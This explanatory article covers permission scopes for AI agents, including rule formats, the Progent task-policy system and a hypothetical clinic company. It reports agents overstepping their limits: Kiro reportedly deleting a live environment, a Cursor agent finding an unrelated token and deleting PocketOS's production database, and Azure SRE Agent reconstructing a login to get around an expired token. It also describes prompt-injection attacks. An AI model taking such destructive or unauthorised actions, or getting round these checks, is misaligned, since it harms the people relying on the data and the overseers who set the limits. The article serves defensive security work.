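# Limits on what AI agents may read, and tightening them during an incident

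## What an agent can reach, and what a guardrail is

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools such as a shell, a database client or a web service. Organisations use agents to write code, query databases and operate servers. An agent with enough access to do that work can also leak a password, overwrite a record or take a service offline, so organisations set limits on which systems and data it may reach. These limits most often exclude credentials (keys, tokens and passwords), the live databases that customers depend on, and data whose disclosure the law restricts. The limits can also change while an agent is running, usually because something has gone wrong.

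As an example, a hypothetical company sells appointment and records software to medical clinics. Its operations agent investigates faults and proposes fixes. The agent works near four resources. The code repository holds the product's source code. The staging database is a test copy filled with made-up patients. The production database is live, and its patients table holds the names, phone numbers and diagnoses of real people. The deployment key is a credential that lets anyone who holds it change the code running in production for every clinic. The company wants the agent to work freely on the repository and staging, and to stay away from production and the key.

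### The loop

Suppose an engineer at the company asks the agent why appointment reminders go out an hour late. The request goes first to the harness, the software around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the engineer's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which usually runs on an outside provider's servers. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as the shell tool and a command that prints a file. The harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. A single request can lead to hundreds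 of tool calls.

An agent's context is the text that accumulates as it works. The model only produces text, and the harness, the software around the model, turns some of that text into actions such as opening a file or a database. A more capable model may find better uses for a tool, but it gains no access that the harness lacks.

### Where the reach comes from

An agent's reach depends first on its tools, which vary widely in what they can do. One of Bolin's examples is a tool that only returns weather alerts for a US state. A shell tool runs any command, so it can do whatever the machine permits.

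The credentials behind the tools matter as much as the tools. The clinic company's database client logs in under some account, and the database server applies that account's permissions whether a person or a model wrote the query. If the client uses a senior engineer's account, the agent has that engineer's access. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), deputy security chief at the AI company Anthropic, separates agents that run under their own single-purpose accounts from agents that use the credentials of an employee at the keyboard. Clinton thinks the trouble comes from agents between the two, which act under a person's identity in systems that person is not watching.

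Finally, an agent's reach depends on its surroundings, which are the files on the machine where its tools run and the network addresses that machine can contact. Suppose somebody at the clinic company once left the deployment key in a settings file on the agent's server. Even though nobody gave the agent the key, a shell command that prints the file will put the key in the agent's context. If the server can also contact the deployment system, the agent can use the key.

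These sources of reach add up because most agents have no internal barriers between their tools. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, observed that agents by default operate as one principal (the entity to which a system grants access) that can call any tool at any time. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from cyber security agencies in five countries, describes a scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the agent's own identity.

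### Guardrails and scopes

A guardrail is a rule that an organisation sets on what an agent may reach or do, whatever mechanism enforces it. Together, the guardrails in force at a given moment determine the agent's permission scope, which is the set of actions it may take on resources and the conditions on those actions. For the clinic company's agent, the scope might include reading and writing every table in staging, reading every file in the repository, and changing the main branch of the code if a person approves. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin reduce this to what an agent can touch and when it must ask.

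The effective scope is what the agent can do given every rule, credential and alternative route. It is often wider than the permission scope on paper. The key in the settings file is one way this happens, and a rule that covers only one of several routes to the same file is another. A University of Vermont guide to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, explains that the sandbox (restrictions enforced by the operating system) governs shell commands and the programs they start, but not the agent's built-in tool for reading files. If an administrator blocks a folder only in the sandbox settings, the agent can still read it with that tool. Codex has a similar gap. According to Bolin, its sandbox applies only to its own shell tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

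An agent can also reach a system through another agent. Clinton describes an incident-response agent at Anthropic that had read-only access to production logs, access to the messaging service Slack, and the ability to draft a document. In November 2025 the company moved it to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the root cause before any human had arrived, then used Slack to ask a second agent, which had access to the code, to write the fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went to production. This is one company's account of its own product, but the mechanism doesn't depend on unusual assumptions. Permission to send messages was in effect permission to request code changes, which nobody had recognized until the agent requested one.

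### Least privilege and default deny

The principles behind such limits date from about 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles for controlling what programs may do with stored information. The best known, least privilege, is that every program and every user should have only the access the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies to well-behaved programs as much as to hostile ones.

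Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, now usually called default deny, the system refuses every request unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. Suppose an engineer at the clinic company backs up the production database under a new name and forgets to tell anyone. If the agent may open only the databases on a list, it can't read the backup, and anyone who needs it to will soon complain. If the list instead names the databases the agent may not open, the agent can read the backup, and nothing in ordinary work will reveal the error.

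Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the results of earlier checks, because somebody has to update those results whenever permissions change. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can have the same fault, since an attacker can exploit an outdated approval if the system checks permissions only at start-up. The rule that an agent may propose a change but a person must approve it comes from separation of privilege, which requires two keys even where one might be enough. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all of these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves careful review but may be acceptable.

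Least privilege is awkward to apply to agents because it presupposes that someone knows what the job requires. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent instead works from a request in ordinary language, which may change a minute later. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in a project tracker saying that the work is done. That requires access only to one page and one comment box. Then the user asks for a summary of the issue. The agent now needs different permissions, but its context already contains text that outsiders may have written, so it is a poor basis for deciding what those permissions should be. Wiping the context first would be safe but would discard the work so far.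 *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the American standards institute NIST, asks the public how to set least privilege when an agent's actions are unpredictable.

An organisation that cannot predict each action can still fit the agent's scope to a role, such as "investigates faults in staging", and accept that the scope will be wider than most individual requests need. Some sources agree that access should be narrow but disagree about whether agents should do sensitive work at all. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Clinton, whose employer sells agents, replies in effect that a flat refusal leads employees to connect agents where nobody can see them.

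### Refusals, instructions and filters

Several other things restrain an agent, and people often call them guardrails too. A model may refuse a request because its developer trained it to. Christodorescu and colleagues stress that a guarantee of this kind is statistical: it holds with some probability that depends on the input. An organisation may also write an instruction into the prompt, for instance "do not query the patients table". That influences which calls the model produces and leaves the harness just as able to carry them out. Anthropic draws the line in its documentation for Claude Code, where the harness enforces permission rules and the prompt only shapes what the model attempts. (The same rule can exist in both forms. Codex puts a description of its sandbox into the prompt, which informs the model about the limit while the sandbox imposes it.)

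An output filter acts on the text that the model produces for the user. If the clinic company's agent queries the patients table and a filter blanks out the names in its reply, the names are still in the agent's context. An access guardrail acts earlier, when the agent requests a resource.

### Reading, changing and deleting

Permissions also differ by the action they allow. Saltzer and Schroeder followed the security specialists of their day in dividing violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and denial of use to people entitled to it. Reading the patients table risks release. Changing an allergy entry is modification, and the clinic may not notice the change until a doctor relies on the entry. Deleting the table denies its use to everyone.

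"Write" access often allows an agent to delete data as well as change it. In another scenario from the joint guidance, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs while it is there, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow that. Clinton suggests that an organisation worried about losing its production database remove the delete action from the agent's tools, but he cautions that an agent with a browser or a command line may reach the same result another way. Some changes also cannot be undone. A notice of 11 August from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites a press report about an assistant that altered bookings in a gym's system for its user and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not reverse.

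When an agent reads a file, it also copies it. Whatever a tool returns is added to the context, and the harness sends the context to the provider again with each further call. Some customers have agreements under which the provider does not retain their data, as Bolin mentions, but the data is still sent. Default settings have restricted reading less than writing because it looks harmless by comparison. In September 2025, Anthropic's documentation described a Claude Code that could write only within the project folder but could read files outside it, which is useful for consulting system libraries.

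Copies can end up in other places too. When a context grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, which may still contain the copied data. An agent with a long-term memory may save a detail for later sessions. An agent may also pass a detail to another agent. The worst outcome Clinton could construct for the exchange over Slack was a line from the production logs turning up in a code change. Less obviously, copies can end up in logs. Clinton notes that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, by default includes the content of prompts in the activity stream that administrators can send to their security monitoring system. If an engineer at the clinic company pastes a patient's record into a prompt, the record may end up in a log that is open to far more people than the patients table is.

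The dependable time to stop a disclosure is before the agent reads the information, because it can hardly be called back afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder called controlling information after its release "putting strings on information", and found in 1975 that systems capable of it were rare and incomplete. One system of the time labelled every output file with the highest classification of anything that had gone into it. Booth and colleagues are still asking how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources.

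Kim and colleagues explain that any text in an agent's context, including text from strangers, can influence its next action. In their example, a user asks an agent to find the installation guide for a program and follow it. The agent finds a fake guide and runs its commands, which gives an attacker control of the machine. A harmful instruction hidden in material an agent reads is called a prompt injection, but the fake guide worked without one because the user had already asked the agent to follow whatever guide it found. Limits on what an agent reads can therefore protect the systems it can change as well as the secrets it can see.

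### Changing the limits while the agent runs

An incident is an event, such as an outage, intrusion or data leak, that harms a service or its data and that people must contain while it is happening. Someone might tighten an agent's limits during an incident because the agent may be causing the damage, because an intruder may be controlling it, or because investigators want fewer things to change while they look for the cause.

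Saltzer and Schroeder had already described this difficulty, using the example of an owner who withdraws a user's access to a file while the user is working on it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file contains sensitive data, but cutting the user off at once may badly disrupt the work. The clinic company would face the same choice with an agent halfway through restructuring a table. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that providing for such changes is at least as important as setting the static rules.

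## How a permission scope is defined

Before anyone can tighten an agent's limits, somebody has to write them in a form that software can check. They are usually written as rules, each of which permits or forbids the requests that match its four parts. The principal is the person, group or agent making the request. The action is what the principal wants to do, and the resource is the file, table or system that the action affects. The condition is anything else that must be true, for instance that a second person has approved.

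The clinic company's rule about the main branch fits this form. The principal is the operations agent, the action is merging code, the resource is the main branch, and the condition is a person's approval.

### Rules in three products

Real rules often leave some of these parts out. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* gives this example of a file that an administrator places on every developer's machine to control Claude Code:

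```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Read(./.env)",
      "Read(./secrets/**)"
    ],
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"
  },
  "allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": true
}
```

The list after "deny" holds two rules. In the first, the action is reading and the resource is the `.env` file in the folder where the agent is working. Programmers commonly keep a program's settings in a file with that name, often including passwords and keys. The second covers everything in the `secrets` folder. Neither rule has a condition, and neither names a principal, because the settings file applies to Claude Code on that machine whoever is using it. The next setting turns off a mode that bypasses permission checks. The last one makes Claude Code ignore any permission rules in the developer's own files, so a developer can't add an exception.

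The equivalent for Codex, in OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, is a list of paths:

```toml
[permissions.filesystem]
deny_read = [
  "/**/*.env",
  "~/.ssh",
]
```

The first pattern is broader than Anthropic's because it matches any file ending in `.env` anywhere on the disk. The second is the folder that normally holds a user's SSH keys. Developers cannot weaken this list with local settings. While the list is in force, Codex also will not run in its unrestricted mode, where it could not apply the list.

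Cedar, an open-source language for access rules, has a place for all four parts. These two rules adapt examples from Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies*, the documentation for a commercial platform that runs agents, to the clinic company:

```
permit (
  principal in Group::"engineers",
  action == Action::"McpServerTool.call",
  resource is McpServerTool in McpServer::"staging-db"
);

forbid (
  principal in Group::"trainees",
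  action == Action::"McpServerTool.call",
  resource == McpServerTool::"delete_rows"
) when {
  resource in McpServer::"staging-db"
};
```

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The first rule lets anyone in the engineers group call any tool that the staging database's server offers. The second stops trainees from calling one of those tools, `delete_rows`. The condition after `when` limits this second rule to the staging server. Cedar identifies a tool by its name alone, so without that condition the rule would block `delete_rows` on every server. A trainee who is also in the engineers group can use all the other staging tools.

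Redpanda handles permits more cautiously than forbids. A rule can cover a whole family of actions, such as every kind of "get", and the family grows when Redpanda adds new types of resource. A permit for the family would automatically grow too, so the platform rejects it unless it names a single resource type. The platform accepts the equivalent forbid because any growth would only block more actions. Redpanda also includes a forbid that customers can't edit, which stops every agent from creating credentials or lifting the controls that contain agents. Without such a rule, an agent with one careless grant could expand its own scope.

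Conditions on Redpanda's platform can test a resource's tags and creator, the requester's groups, and the network address the request came from. When an agent on the platform acts for a person, the request comes from the platform's network and doesn't carry the person's address, so a rule that admits only office addresses would block the agent even when the person is in the office.

### When rules conflict

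Two rules often match the same request, and products differ in which rule they apply. Redpanda uses Cedar and refuses a request unless a permit rule matches it, and a matching forbid rule overrides any matching permit rules. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes Codex's permission profiles, a beta feature in which the rule with the more specific path applies, and a deny rule takes precedence only when the paths are equally specific.

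Codex and Cedar treat exceptions to a deny rule differently. In OpenAI's example, a profile denies access to `~/Documents` and allows writing to `~/Documents/codex`. Codex lets the agent write in the inner folder because the rule for that folder is more specific. If the same rules were written as a Cedar forbid and a Cedar permit, the forbid would also block the agent from the inner folder. To get the same result as Codex, the policy writer has to put the exception in the forbid itself, using an `unless` clause.

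Cedar's scheme is easier to review. A reviewer who reads one forbid knows that no permit elsewhere can override it, while a reviewer of a Codex profile also has to check for narrower rules that might reopen access. However, only someone who can edit the Cedar forbid can make an exception to it.

The order of entries can also determine which limits apply. Codex administrators can assign different requirements to different groups of users, and if a user belongs to several groups, Codex applies only the first matching entry. Suppose the clinic company's first entry makes the sandbox read-only and its second requires approvals. An engineer in both groups gets the read-only sandbox but no approval requirement. For shell commands, Codex instead applies the strictest matching rule, and administrators can only write rules that forbid a command or ask for approval.

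Policies can also come from several sources, such as a web console and a file on the machine. Codex merges them field by field, and the higher-ranked source wins where two set the same field. Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores most of what the others contain. If the clinic company sets an approved model in the console and puts its `Read(./.env)` denial in the file, Claude Code drops the denial without a warning, although its status command lists the skipped source. Codex would keep an equivalent denial if the settings were split the same way. Anthropic now offers a setting that merges the sources, but an administrator has to turn it on.

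### Whose authority counts

An agent usually acts for somebody, so its own rules are only part of the calculation. If every route to a resource passes through a check, the effective scope is:

**effective scope = (role ∩ person ∩ task ∩ environment) − forbidden**

The symbol ∩ keeps only the actions that appear in all the sets. The role set is what the organisation lets this agent do. The person set is what the person making the request may do, and the task set is what the request needs. The environment set is what the surroundings permit, such as the network addresses the machine can contact. The subtraction removes whatever a deny rule covers. An unchecked route, such as the key in the settings file, makes the real scope wider than the formula gives.

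The person set exists because an agent should never give callers more authority than they already have. Norm Hardy described the classic failure in 1988 and called it the confused deputy. A compiler had permission to write in a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. The same folder held the billing records. A user without access to those records asked the compiler to write its debugging output to a file and gave the name of the billing file. The compiler used its own permission to overwrite it.

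An agent with a broad role can make the same mistake for anyone who can send it a message. In a mild case, Clinton's incident-response agent got a code change by asking a second agent for it. Redpanda guards against this by allowing a tool call only if the person the agent acts for has a grant. If no person is involved, it checks for a grant to the agent itself.

To see the sets at work, suppose the clinic company writes this policy for its operations agent:

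1. The agent may read any file in the repository.
2. The agent may read and write any table in staging.
3. The agent may merge code into the main branch if someone other than the requester has approved it.
4. The agent may never touch the production patients table or read the deployment key, whatever other rules permit.
5. The agent may do nothing that the requester could not do.
6. The agent may do nothing that these rules do not permit.

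| Request | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer asks why reminders are late, and the agent opens the reminder code. | Allow | Rule 1 covers the file, and the engineer may read it too. |
| A contractor who can only read the repository asks the agent to correct an appointment in staging. | Refuse | Rule 2 covers the agent, but the contractor has no access to staging. |
| An engineer asks the agent to merge a fix that nobody has reviewed. | Hold | The condition in rule 3 is not yet true. |
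| The database administrator asks the agent to count blank diagnoses in the production patients table. | Refuse | The administrator may read the table, but rule 4 forbids it to the agent. |
| An engineer asks the agent to look up a booking in the production appointments table. | Refuse | No rule permits it, so rule 6 applies. |
| While investigating the reminders, the agent tries to delete every row of the staging appointments table. | Allow | Rule 2 covers writing, and the engineer could do the same. |

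Because of the fourth verdict, the administrator has to run the query by hand. The last verdict is probably a mistake, since nobody investigating late reminders needs to empty a table. The policy has no rule about the task, so it treats this deletion the same as a useful edit.

The same gap matters for prompt injection. If a planted email contains instructions for an agent to forward its user's inbox to a stranger, the person set allows this because the user is entitled to forward email to anyone, and only the task set excludes it.

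### Progent: a policy for each task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built *Progent*, a system that writes a separate policy for each task. It sits between the agent and its tools and checks every call. A Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the inputs. For example, a rule might allow the Slack messaging tool only when the recipient is `alice`. Conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is on a list, or match text against a pattern. Progent checks the forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks any call that matches neither.

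Each rule also has a fallback for blocked calls. Progent can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message. By default, it returns a message that explains the refusal and tells the agent to try something else, so one blocked call doesn't have to end the task.

People can write policies by hand, and these stay fixed across tasks. An organisation might use one to forbid a dangerous tool altogether. If a fixed policy explicitly allows or forbids a call, Progent follows it. Otherwise Progent uses the task policy, which a language model writes from the user's request and the list of tools. The model writes this policy before seeing any outside text, so an attacker's email can't influence the first version. The design assumes that the user's request is honest.

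The policy then has to change as the agent learns more. In the paper's running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the request in an email from Alice with a certain subject line. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent messages to be posted to Slack, so the policy model proposes adding tools to read email, look up the Slack account and post there. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that recipient. Then the agent reads a planted message with instructions to forward the inbox to an attacker. This may trick the policy model into proposing to add the tool that sends email.

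Progent classifies these proposals with logic rather than the model's judgment. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* is a narrowing when *A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*, meaning that it allows nothing the old one didn't. Anything else is an expansion, even a proposal that removes ten permissions and adds one. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied, checks for any call that the new policy allows and the old one blocks. Progent applies narrowings automatically and sends expansions for approval. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink or stay the same, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

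As a further precaution, a model first checks, without seeing a tool call's result, whether the call could justify a policy update. A model reads the result and drafts a new policy only if the call passes this check.

The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work, with attacks planted in what the tools return. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, served as both the agent and the policy writer. Without a defence, 39.9% of attacks succeeded. A fixed initial policy cut this to 2.5%. With updates switched on and every expansion approved automatically, to imitate a careless user, 1.0% succeeded. With a human reviewing the policies, none did. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones, and hand-written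 rules stopped those too. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

Progent kept the attack success rate below 5% whichever model wrote the policies. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the rate was only 6.8% without a defence and fell to 0.5% with Progent. Attacks designed to trick the model writing the policies raised the success rate only slightly.

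These numbers are good evidence that task policies block unwanted actions. They are much weaker evidence about limits on reading, because the AgentDojo tests used a fixed policy that allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task. The zero with human review also depends on the assumption that the reviewer is alert to security and would reject a malicious recipient. The researchers left out two attacks that steered the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because booking a hotel was within the task's permissions and Progent can't stop an agent from using a permitted tool badly.

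### Tasks nobody can list in advance

Task policies face the same objection as least privilege in general, which is that someone, or some model, has to know what the job needs. This is easy enough for "post this summary to Slack" but much harder for "find out why the reminders are late", where the cause might be in the code, the job scheduler, a time-zone setting or the data.

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes this kind of work on Amazon's Kiro team, whose agent investigates alarms from the team's own service. Each result determines the next query, and the evidence may be spread over dozens of accounts, so nobody could list the necessary queries beforehand.

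Progent lets the policy grow during the task. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed approval. But many of the tasks had clearly defined goals, which Shi and colleagues give as one reason the first policy succeeded even when it was left unchanged. An investigation would probably need a larger share of expansions, and a tired engineer who receives dozens of requests at night may start approving them without reading. Denying them automatically avoids this but may leave the agent unable to finish.

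The Kiro team gives its agent read-only access to the relevant accounts instead of trying to predict its queries. Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls are reads, and the rest can require approval. This is a team's favourable account of its own product, but separating reads from other calls is sensible for investigations. It does mean accepting that the agent will read broadly and that what it reads will be copied into contexts and logs.

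So the objection seems right about exact lists, but it matters less for the other parts of the formula. The clinic company can decide its agent's role and what each employee may do without predicting how an investigation will go. It can also exclude the deployment key, because no plausible explanation for late reminders requires the agent to have it. But the company gives up protection inside the wide scope that remains, where the agent could still empty the staging table.

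### Agents with an engineer's whole role

Some organisations don't define a separate role set and let the agent run with the permissions of the engineer who started it. The role and person sets are then identical, so intersecting them removes no permissions.

A reported outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, involved this arrangement. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let the Kiro coding agent make changes to a live system in mid-December. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that carried the story, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, adds that the system lets customers explore their AWS spending and that the interruption affected parts of mainland China.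 Futurism's *Internal Saboteur* reports that employees also told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of an operator.

Amazon disputed the story in a public statement. It attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Only one service in one of its 39 regions was affected, and no customer had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, and that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that the company neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment.

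Employees also said that another AI tool had caused an earlier outage. In its statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but according to The Decoder, the company said that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements can be true only if the incident happened somewhere Amazon doesn't count as AWS, or had no effect that Amazon counts.

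The two accounts disagree less about the access than about who was to blame. In both, the agent worked with an engineer's permissions, which Amazon concedes were too broad. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, though an engineer might have hesitated before deleting a live environment. A separate role for the agent, without the delete action, would have prevented the deletion.

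Amazon says it responded with numerous safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. Peer review adds a condition to the access rule, so an engineer's role is no longer enough on its own. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the requirement covers access by an agent. Jacobs also reports extra staff training in the use of AI tools. Separate incidents on Amazon's retail site led to reports of new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools, but Amazon told Fortune (2026) that those reports were inaccurate.

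A survey suggests that excess access is common, although 1Password, the company that ran it, sells password and credential software. It surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in May and June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, about four in ten organisations had agents that reached data nobody had cleared them to use. Across the whole sample, agents touched about twice as much data as people had approved. Among developers who use agents, 33% said their company had suffered a breach or security incident tied to non-human accounts with too many privileges.

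The figure for data touched is the least reliable of these, because respondents had to judge what their agents had reached and may have had little evidence. One network administrator described their company's audit trails for non-human accounts as "basically nonexistent". The developers could report their own habits more reliably, and 40% said they give agents persistent access to systems and secrets that continues after the task ends.

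## Why deployment keys and other credentials are kept from agents

Rule 4 of the clinic company's policy forbids the agent even to read the deployment key, although reading a file changes nothing. The argument for such a rule has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system that receives a valid credential does whatever the credential allows, no matter who sent it.
2. An agent that has read a credential can copy it and use the copy outside the rules on its tools.
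3. Permission to read a credential is therefore, in effect, permission to do everything the credential allows.

This is why the deployment key left in the settings file was dangerous even though nobody had given it to the agent. How dangerous a particular key is depends on what it permits, where it works and how long it lasts.

### What a key gives its holder

Many credentials are bearer tokens, which give access to whoever holds them. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes this arrangement at Railway, a cloud hosting company. When a caller presents a token to Railway's API (the interface through which programs send it commands) and names an operation, Railway runs it, whether the caller is a deployment script or an agent.

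A network-bound key is an exception to the first premise, because the system accepts it only from certain addresses. Someone who copies such a key to a laptop elsewhere can't use it, but the agent often can, since organisations tend to run agents on machines that can reach the systems the agents work on.

Narrowing a credential's scope limits what its holder can do. In January 2026, Cloudflare (2026), which sells network and security services, introduced a token permission that allows the holder to end users' sessions but not to change an organisation's settings. An agent that read a token with only this permission could still cause a nuisance by logging everyone out, but it couldn't rewrite the access settings.

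Many credentials are much broader than the job they serve. Qovery (2026), a hosting platform, explains that a token allowed to modify an environment can often delete it as well, because the token carries a role that bundles the two permissions. The company now offers tokens that list the permitted actions one by one. Some credentials can't be narrowed at all. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, warns users of Prisma Postgres, a hosted database, that anyone with its connection string can read and write the whole database. (A connection string is a line of text that contains a database's address and password.)

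A key can also give more access than its scope suggests, because the access depends on every system that accepts the key. In October 2026 an attacker partly escaped the isolation around a build on Railway and copied a credential from the machine running it. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), Railway intended this credential only for completing builds. But an internal task scheduler accepted it as a trusted client, and the attacker used the scheduler to read records of other builds, including some of the passwords and keys in them. The credential also gave access to a copy of Railway's source code, which helped the attacker find more weaknesses. The attacker eventually decrypted stored variables from as many as 100,000 customer workspaces. The attacker was an intruder, not a customer's agent, but the scheduler would have accepted the credential from an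 agent too.

### What happens to copies

NordLayer, a network security company, used its own monitoring product to find a simple example of the second premise. An employee wanted an AI assistant to fetch pages from the company's documentation system, but the approved connection appeared to block this. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, the employee asked whether a new API token provided another route, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The restriction on the approved connection was still in force, but it didn't apply to requests made with the token.

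Agents also copy keys by accident. When a developer approves a command in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the exact command to a file in the project folder. If the command contains a key, the file will too, as GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* shows with a dummy token. Apiiro, an application security company, found 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub. Most contained no secrets, but Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro counted 2,539 secrets, including the owner password of a medical-records database.

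Short-lived keys limit this kind of harm because an expired key is harmless in a public file. They do less against someone who uses a key immediately, but they limit how long a stolen key works if nobody notices the theft. In the October attack, Railway revoked the build credential ten hours after it was stolen.

Making credentials expire doesn't help if the agent can get new ones. Azure SRE Agent is Microsoft's agent for investigating and repairing faults in cloud services. In an early test described by Microsoft, with no attacker involved, the agent was preparing a code change when its short-lived GitHub token expired. To get around this, it read the source code of its harness, which was on the same machine, and used it to reconstruct GitHub's login procedure. It then started a login and asked a researcher to complete it. Afterward it saved the new access token to disk, along with a refresh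 token that could be exchanged for more access tokens.

An agent that can read a key can do whatever the key allows, for as long as it works and from wherever it works, so the need to hide a key depends on those limits. A ten-minute key that can only be used to read one test repository may add nothing to what the agent can already do, and is hardly worth hiding. The clinic company's deployment key can be used to change the software at every clinic, so letting the agent read it effectively lets the agent deploy.

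### What organisations usually exclude

| Resource | What it is | Why organisations exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| `.env` files | Settings for a program, often including database passwords and keys for outside services | An agent that opens the file for one setting reads all the others too. |
| SSH directories | Private keys for logging in to servers and code repositories | The holder can log in as the user wherever a system accepts the key. |
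| Cloud credentials | Keys to an organisation's account with a cloud provider | An administrator's key can create, change or delete almost anything in the account. |
| Environment variables | Values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts | Commands that the agent runs usually inherit them, so it can read a key without opening a file. |
| CI secrets | Keys for continuous integration, the automated system that tests, builds and often releases software | They often include the deployment key. |
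| Signing keys | Private keys that prove a piece of software came from the organisation | The holder can make a malicious update look genuine. |

Many coding agents can reach most of these credentials by default. Dartmouth College's guidance, *Securing Agentic Workflows*, points out that they run with the same system permissions as the user. An agent on a developer's laptop can therefore open the developer's SSH keys unless something prevents it.

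A rule about files can miss several of the entries in the table. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* explains that when GitLab's agents run on a developer's machine, their file tools skip any file the project has told Git to ignore, which commonly includes `.env`, but their shell commands can still read those files. The agents can also read every environment variable in the session except three named tokens. If a developer has loaded a cloud key into the session under any other name, the agent can print it.

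Keys also turn up in files that an agent is supposed to read. Many projects contain an instruction file that a coding agent loads at the start of every session. *The New .env*, a study of these files by the security company Radware, found live keys in some of them. In more than 80% of cases, a person had typed the key in, usually to get a tool working, and had forgotten to remove it. An organisation can't solve this by denying the agent access to the file, because the agent needs the instructions.

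### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder and its hosting company, Railway, agree about the request that deleted the database but disagree about the tokens and the backups.

The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, it ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database's files. It had no token for this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses where customers find a service.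 He writes that nothing in Railway's process for creating tokens warned him that the token could also delete volumes.

The agent sent a single request, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says it took nine seconds. The volume turned out to hold the production database. Railway stored the backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too. The newest backup that PocketOS could recover was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

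When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. He treats the reply as a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* is more cautious, since a language model can produce apologetic text without understanding what it did. The reply is weak evidence of the agent's reasons, but it is much clearer that written rules against destructive actions were in place and didn't stop the request.

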